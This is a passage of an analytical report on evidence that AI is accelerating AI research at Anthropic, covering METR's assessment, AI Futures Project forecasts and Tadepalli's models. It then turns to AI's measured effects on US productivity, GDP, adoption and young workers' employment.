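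Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

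Tests of specific research tasks give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In another test, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Both tests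 give AI a clear score to improve, which much research lacks.

### What remains slow

Experiments take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

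Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe this limit:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI multiplied labour by four and computing power stayed the same, software progress would only roughly double. Using that doubling in the calibration instead of the reported fourfold gain lowers the loop strength to about 0.3.

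AI is also weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic reports that Claude still performs much worse when it has to choose goals than when it carries out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic thinks people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, telling whether a result can be trusted and knowing when to abandon an approach. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si and colleagues, 2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly relative to people's. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, 2026) found weaknesses in AI's research judgement and in how it carried out the work.

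Anthropic has also tested whether its models' judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the test measures improvement between models but does not show that AI has better judgement than researchers. Choosing the next step in an investigation may also be easier than choosing what to investigate, because the model is given the problem and the evidence so far.

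Anthropic expects human review to become another limit on AI development if its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude already does some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Surveys and tests measure parts of research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also tried to measure the result by checking whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

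*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimates overall that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

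When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Progress can also accelerate without AI doing more of the research, because a new kind of model can speed it up for a while, whether people or AI invented it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether steady or accelerating curves better predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

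METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest.

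Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other AI developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's own rules, which the company reaches if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish this from 2. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"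 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

A doubling does not show that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. With a loop strength of 0.6, feedback could eventually make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without it, provided that companies kept adding researchers and chips at the same rate. Progress would then settle at the faster pace instead of continuing to accelerate. We might therefore expect a speedup like METR's estimate from a loop below the threshold, although a stronger loop could look the same at first.

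### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the loop is about to become much stronger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's two main figures and conclude that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026.

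All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

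Several methods support the forecast:

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
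| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The fourth method uses nearly the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues estimated at 9 percent. Lifland and colleagues argue that each extra point must recently have become more valuable to researchers, and they extrapolate that rise. The December date is based on the assumption that staff reports of AI's help are accurate. The July date is based on the assumption that AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago, so the whole speed-up has happened since.

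The methods give similar results partly because several of them rely on the same evidence, either METR's estimate for one company or that company's accounts of its own work. The group also found no convincing explanation for why its model had failed to predict the speed-up, which is a reason to be cautious about using an adjusted version of the model.

The *AI 2027* group's assessments have changed quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. By November, the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group was right to revise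 its view after such a surprise, but another good or bad measurement could move the forecast just as far.

Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in research computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If a twofold speed-up were the product of two equal factors, one of them AI, AI's factor would be 1.4 instead of 1.7.

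METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training. Tadepalli's objection concerns computing power for experiments, so the two claims don't contradict each other. The extra chips may also be partly due to AI, since the company bought them in part because AI had produced more ideas to test. But a gain that needs extra chips does not count towards self-sustaining acceleration.

### A second calibration

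A month after Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, put the odds of a self-sustaining acceleration much closer to even. He criticises models in which enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

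His own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

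For efficiency, the test is a simple ratio:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli estimates this as 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

He estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

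He then ran 200,000 simulations in which the inputs varied across their plausible ranges:

| Condition | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves fast enough | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability improves fast enough | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make progress faster than he estimates.

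The capability estimate may be too high because it assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. A person can decide quickly whether to trust a result, yet Anthropic counts this among the judgements at which people still have an advantage. If many of the remaining tasks depend on such judgements, AI with a longer time horizon will not automate them at the rate Tadepalli calculates.

The two calibrations are closer than their headline results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, close to Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07. They then multiply it by how much AI currently helps research, which lowers the loop strength to 0.6. Tadepalli instead calculates the long-run outcome as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. The loop could therefore be below the threshold today and cross it later, which Cunningham and colleagues also think may happen.

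### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is how fast efficiency is improving inside the leading AI companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Current estimates differ widely. The computing cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of better hardware, but one study of training found that improvements useful at every scale added only about 9 percent a year. Companies could narrow this range by reporting how much computing power successive models need, for training and for running, to reach the same score.

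Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers. Combined with the growth of each input, these shares would show how fast research effort is increasing. They would also help to decide between METR's figure of 80 percent and Tadepalli's figure of less than half. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, to learn how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

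Measuring the value of one more point of capability would take an experiment. A company could randomly assign some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, give them equal computing power, and compare how much they improve an AI system over several months. If a one-point advantage regularly increased progress by more than about 15 percent, the loop would be above the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' main calibration. Measuring progress in the finished system would avoid the problems with self-reports and line counts.

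Companies could repeat such experiments with each new generation of models, because a single result would not show whether the gain per point was rising. They could also report how long each round of improvement takes, a measurement Ord considers neglected. If progress kept speeding up while staff and computing power stayed fixed, that would be direct evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A leading company is unlikely to stop buying chips to test this, but it could fix the staff and computing power of one research group and see whether that group's progress accelerates as its own improvements feed back into its AI tools.

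## What AI has done to output and jobs so far, and what forecasters expect

American productivity has grown about twice as fast since late 2022 as it did in the 2010s, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Building data centres has added far more to GDP growth in some quarters than using AI has. Most firms that use AI use it lightly. The clearest sign of harm to workers is slower hiring of young people in a few occupations.

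### Productivity growth since 2022

BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly report from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives these growth rates for output per hour in businesses other than farms:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Growth since 2019 is well above the rate of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Before the official 2025 figures came out, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated that year's growth at about 1.9 percent.

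Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, estimate that productivity grew about 2.5 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, up from 1.2 percent in the 2010s. To look for AI's part in the increase, they broke it down by industry. A few industries produced nearly all of it. The weakest industries, which together make up 64 percent of the economy, added nothing on balance.

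Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms use AI, by about 2 percentage points a year for every extra 10 percentage points of firms using it. But AI use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry added to the national speed-up. Manufacturing added more to the speed-up than the information industry did, although manufacturers report using AI less. Higher productivity may also be a cause of AI use rather than a result, since productive firms can better afford to try new tools.

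In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the economists found no clear change in this pattern since generative AI arrived. If AI were already driving national productivity, the gap between these industries and the rest should have widened.

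Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity excludes that effect, and it has grown more slowly. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a long period of fast productivity growth. For the end of 2025, the estimated chance was 57 percent based on output per hour but 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

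### Data centres and GDP

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it productively. In the third quarter of 2026, American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4 percent, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

Much of that equipment is imported, which sharply reduces its effect on GDP. If an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports because the servers were produced abroad. The purchase therefore adds nothing to American GDP. If the company also pays American builders $40 million to put up a building for the servers, GDP rises by $40 million.

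The most striking estimates of AI's contribution to growth do not subtract imports. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that removes investment in data centres and information technology from growth in early 2025. The calculation does not also remove the matching imports, so it overstates how much growth depended on AI. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a later estimate by Soto and colleagues for the first quarter of 2026. After subtracting 0.45 percentage points for imports of computers and parts, they estimate that AI spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualised growth.

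The balance between technology investment and imports shifted again in the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software raised that growth by about as much as imports of computers and chips lowered it.

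These sums leave out indirect effects. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI has also raised consumer spending, because people whose shares have gained value spend more. But he thinks AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and construction excluding data centres has declined since the start of 2025. Some of what AI adds to GDP therefore replaces other projects.

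*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by White House economic advisers, compares AI investment to railway investment during the Industrial Revolution. It calculates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. It puts American railway investment at 0.2 percent of GDP in 1830, 0.9 percent in 1839 and 2.6 percent at its peak in 1854.

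The AI figure is an increase in spending, while the railway figures are total spending in a year. Railway investment rose by about 0.1 percent of GDP a year between 1830 and 1854, so AI investment has grown much faster. None of these figures measures what people gained from using the technology, which is what Crafts estimated for British steam.

### How fast people and firms took up AI

Surveys of AI use give very different results. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) gives another figure for use among workers. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

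| Source | Group surveyed | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | American firms of all sizes | March 2026 | 17% |
| McKinsey | Mostly large corporations | November 2025 | 88% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Rubinton and Patro | American workers, generative AI only | August 2025 | 37% |
| Gallup | American workers, at work | Late 2025 | 50% (13% daily) |
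| Pew Research Center | American workers, for at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |

Large firms use AI far more than small ones, which explains much of the gap between McKinsey's and the Census Bureau's estimates of AI use. Estimates also depend on what counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues include robots, driverless vehicles and older kinds of machine learning, and only 41 percent of the firms in their survey use AI to generate text.

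Hours of use allow a better comparison with earlier technologies. The executives in the survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees use it for about 1.8 hours, or between 4 and 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first commercial power stations. By this rough comparison, AI reached a similar share in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Leaving out AI agents that work unattended probably understates how much work AI does.

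AI has spread quickly, but the typical user has not had to spend much on it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) studies AI's effects through a survey of American executives. The May 2026 version, which covers 734 executives, finds that AI use at most firms is widespread but shallow and consists largely of subscriptions. The typical firm has added little equipment, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology.

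A factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas a firm today can rent AI from a company that has already built the data centre. This removes one cause of the delays seen with steam and electricity, but firms still need to reorganise their work, and one that has only bought subscriptions may not have started.

### What executives report and expect

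Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent reported that it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee.

On average, executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over the three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. By Çakır Melek and Miller's figures, annual American productivity growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the executives are right, AI's use inside firms explains less than a tenth of that rise.

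Even 0.1 points a year is more than steam added before 1830. Crafts estimated that steam contributed 0.01 to 0.02 points a year for roughly the first sixty years after Watt's patent. The comparison favours AI for two reasons. The AI figure relies on executives' impressions, which are less reliable than records of engines and fuel. It also counts from the release of ChatGPT, although researchers had been building AI systems since the 1950s.

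The executives expect much more from the next three years:

| Expected effect over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| All four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Britain | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Germany | +0.9% | smaller than in the US or Britain |

The 1.4 percent gain, spread over three years, is nearly half a percentage point a year, slightly above steam's peak contribution between 1850 and 1870. The American figure is about three quarters of a point a year, similar to computing's contribution before 1995.

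However, the survey could not have recorded an expectation of radical change. Executives chose among five answers, the highest of which was a productivity gain of more than 5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues counted that answer as 7.5 percent, even if an executive expected productivity to double. They counted smaller gains as 2.5 percent. A quarter of executives expected a small gain and 12 percent expected a large one, and together these answers produce most of the 1.4 percent average.

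Yotzov and colleagues also show that executives' forecasts of their own sales and employment a year ahead have usually been close to the outcome. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts about ordinary business, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about AI, which keeps changing. In less than a year, British executives raised their expected productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent and their expected job losses from 0.8 to 1.4 percent.

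American employees, by contrast, predicted that AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years. Their employers may know more about hiring plans, but neither group estimated how many jobs new firms would create.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from payroll records that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed in 2025. According to Yotzov and colleagues, the three estimate that generative AI reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16 percent in the most exposed occupations, which include programming and customer service. Their method controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company shrinking overall would not produce the result.

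Young programmers may have lost work for reasons unrelated to AI. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Those companies may later have cut junior programming jobs because borrowing had become expensive. Controlling for shocks to the whole firm does not rule this out, because the cuts would fall on particular jobs within it.

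Studies with other methods have found smaller effects or none:

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024.
- Martha Gimbel and colleagues found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its unemployment rate.
- Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment fell where AI could directly replace workers but rose in other sectors that rely on tasks AI can do.

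The Danish study ended before AI agents could do long programming tasks, so it is weak evidence about current systems. National unemployment is also a poor measure of effects on a small group. If an occupation employs 1 percent of all workers and loses a tenth of its jobs, total employment falls by only 0.1 percent, even if none of the displaced workers finds other work.

Soto and colleagues cite evidence that AI is affecting young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs, and British executives who expect cuts say about two thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people. Slower hiring mainly hurts people who never get a first job, and who may then miss the training that would have prepared them for senior ones. Handloom weavers, by contrast, stayed in their trade while their pay collapsed, and hand-spinners lost work they already had.

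The White House chapter argues that AI could increase employment in the occupations it affects. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of two, and competition halves the price of software. If customers then buy three times as much software, employers need 50 percent more programmers. If customers buy only 50 percent more software, a quarter of the programmers lose their jobs. The chapter gives radiologists as a possible example, since their employment is at a historic high despite predictions that AI would replace them.

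Pay in the United States has recently lagged behind output. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent. Labour's share of output in businesses outside farming fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This looks like the pattern Allen described for early industrial Britain, but a single year is weak evidence, and labour's share had been falling since the early 2000s, long before generative AI.

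### Whether AI's effect will fade

An ordinary innovation stops adding to growth once it has spread. Baily and colleagues describe two kinds that raise growth for longer. A general-purpose technology gives firms new reasons to invest as it improves. An invention in the method of invention makes research more efficient. The microscope, for instance, let scientists make discoveries in many fields, and those discoveries raised productivity even in places without microscopes.

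They conclude that generative AI is probably both. They cite its wide use, follow-on products such as coding agents, and the falling cost of computing as signs of a general-purpose technology. A graphics chip that cost $299 in 2024 did about 50 times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip from 2007. By comparison, the yearly cost of steam power in a Lancashire mill fell by about 60 percent in the seventy years after 1800.

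The evidence that AI improves research is thinner. Scientists make up a larger share of the users of Anthropic's Claude models than of the workforce, and since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on their conference calls. These figures show interest in using AI for research, but they don't measure how much it increases research output. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is more direct evidence, but it covers only AI research at one company.

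This second property matters because the boost a general-purpose technology gives to productivity growth can fade. Computing led to many inventions, but the productivity boom it brought in the 1990s ended within about a decade. If AI only improves existing work, its contribution will depend on how long people keep finding new uses for it. If it also speeds up research, it can help produce new technologies that sustain growth as its direct effect declines.

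Even in research, a one-time improvement would raise growth only temporarily. In Jones's equation, with Jones and Tonetti's values, doubling the efficiency of research would at first double the growth rate of technology. As ideas became harder to find, half of the extra growth would disappear in about 14 years, and technology would eventually be 26 percent more advanced than without the doubling. For growth to stay higher, AI would have to keep making research more efficient.

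Baily and colleagues also warn that AI might not raise growth above its recent rate. Earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, contribute to current productivity growth, but their contribution may be waning. If so, generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could raise growth. Conversable Economist similarly says that over the last 150 years, it may have taken one major invention after another just to keep American growth at 2 percent.

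### The case for slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly its abilities improve. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and from the changes people and organisations must make to benefit from those products. Faster progress in methods does not automatically speed up the other two.

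One of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospital use. Hospitals, banks, airlines and others whose mistakes can do serious harm have good reason to test such systems slowly. The law adds delay wherever it requires a licensed person to make a decision or take responsibility for it.

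Organisations also change slowly, for the same reasons that delayed electric factories. Baily and colleagues describe industry studies in which regulation, skill shortages and high costs hold back adoption. Firms may need to combine data from different departments, whose managers may not want to give up control of it.

Physical limits apply to AI's supply as well as its use. A data centre needs a grid connection, which an electricity company may take years to provide. Advanced memory is also scarce. Soto and colleagues note that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, produce about 70 percent of the world's supply of the main type of computer memory. Prices for computers and related equipment had been falling, but according to Baker they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

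People who expect faster change reply that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can read a firm's old software, write and test the code that connects it to a new system, and train staff. Soto and colleagues identify the cost of fitting AI into a firm's own systems as a major obstacle, and much of that work is programming, which AI does particularly well.

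The reply is reasonable, but the weak links described earlier limit its reach. Suppose a firm spends $1 million to introduce AI, with $600,000 going to programming and $400,000 to negotiations, legal approval and retraining. If AI makes the programming ten times cheaper, the total falls to $460,000. More firms will adopt AI, but the remaining steps will soon account for nearly all of the cost and probably most of the delay.

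New firms could avoid much of this by organising themselves around AI from the start. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, younger firms already use AI more than older ones. But even if new firms' share of an industry's sales doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to grow from 1 percent to 100 percent. In medicine or electricity supply, rules on who may enter the industry would probably slow this growth further.

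Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, public services and heavy industry, and weakest for software and AI research, because a technology company can change its working methods without asking a regulator. AI could transform such companies well before it changes the average workplace.

### What forecasters expect

The White House chapter collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP. The estimates are totals over different periods, so the last column shows each one as an average addition to yearly growth.

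| Source | Total gain in GDP | Period | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.1 |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025) | 1–15% | 10 years | 0.1–1.4 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8 |

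The highest of these estimates would bring American growth to roughly 6 percent a year, which is extraordinary for a rich country but far short of explosive growth. All of them assume that AI can replace only some human work. The chapter mentions Hanson's 45 percent growth rate for AI that can do everything people do, but does not otherwise analyse that case. The table therefore offers little guidance on full automation, the possibility that most divides optimists and sceptics.

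The White House economists also suggest that the surge in AI investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, since it raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025. This does not follow, because Acemoglu estimated the economic gains from using AI. Rising spending on data centres would raise GDP even if the finished buildings turned out to be useless.

Commercial forecasts are similarly divided. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic forecasts, although its revision was downward.

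Economists also struggle to forecast growth over much shorter periods. In a survey by the data firm FactSet, they expected American GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The government's first estimate was 3.4 percent, and its second was 4.3 percent.

Some economists who expect modest effects in the near term still take larger ones seriously. Acemoglu, for example, signed the July 2026 statement. The AI Futures Project's forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 concerns AI's abilities, so it could be right even if GDP grew slowly for some years afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish AI's abilities from its economic effects. They say people might keep research jobs after AI could do them as well and as cheaply, if companies or regulators were slow to change.

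### Why the present figures fit two different futures

Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, as the executives' answers imply. That contribution would double every ten years in a slow scenario and every year in a fast one.

| Year | Slow: points added to growth | Fast: points added to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2027 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2028 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
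| 2029 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 2031 | 0.14 | 3.20 |

In 2027 the two futures differ by less than 0.1 points, which is too small to detect in national statistics. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the agency raised it to 2.4 percent within weeks. On these assumptions, the difference between the two futures would not clearly exceed a 0.3-point revision like that one until 2029.

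Measured productivity can fall while a firm prepares to use a new technology. If staff spend a tenth of their time redesigning procedures around AI, the firm produces less for the same hours, and statisticians do not count most of the redesign as investment. The benefit shows up later, when the redesign is finished and output rises. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. It is a plausible explanation for weak early figures, but people could give the same explanation for any disappointing technology for a while, so it needs independent evidence that firms are making such changes.

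Early data on the computer boom were similarly unclear. Using only data up to 1997, the San Francisco Fed's model could not show with certainty that a period of fast growth had begun, although later figures show that one had. Output per hour was a more hopeful sign than total factor productivity, as it is now. A boom can therefore begin with figures like today's, but this example doesn't show how often such figures are followed by one.

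With more detailed evidence, we could tell the two futures apart sooner than with national productivity figures. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in industries exposed to AI than in others, and whether the change in hiring spreads beyond a few groups of workers. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If AI's contribution is doubling annually, the average gain that executives report for the past three years should rise from 0.29 percent to about 0.7 percent by late 2028 and about 1.4 percent by late 2029.
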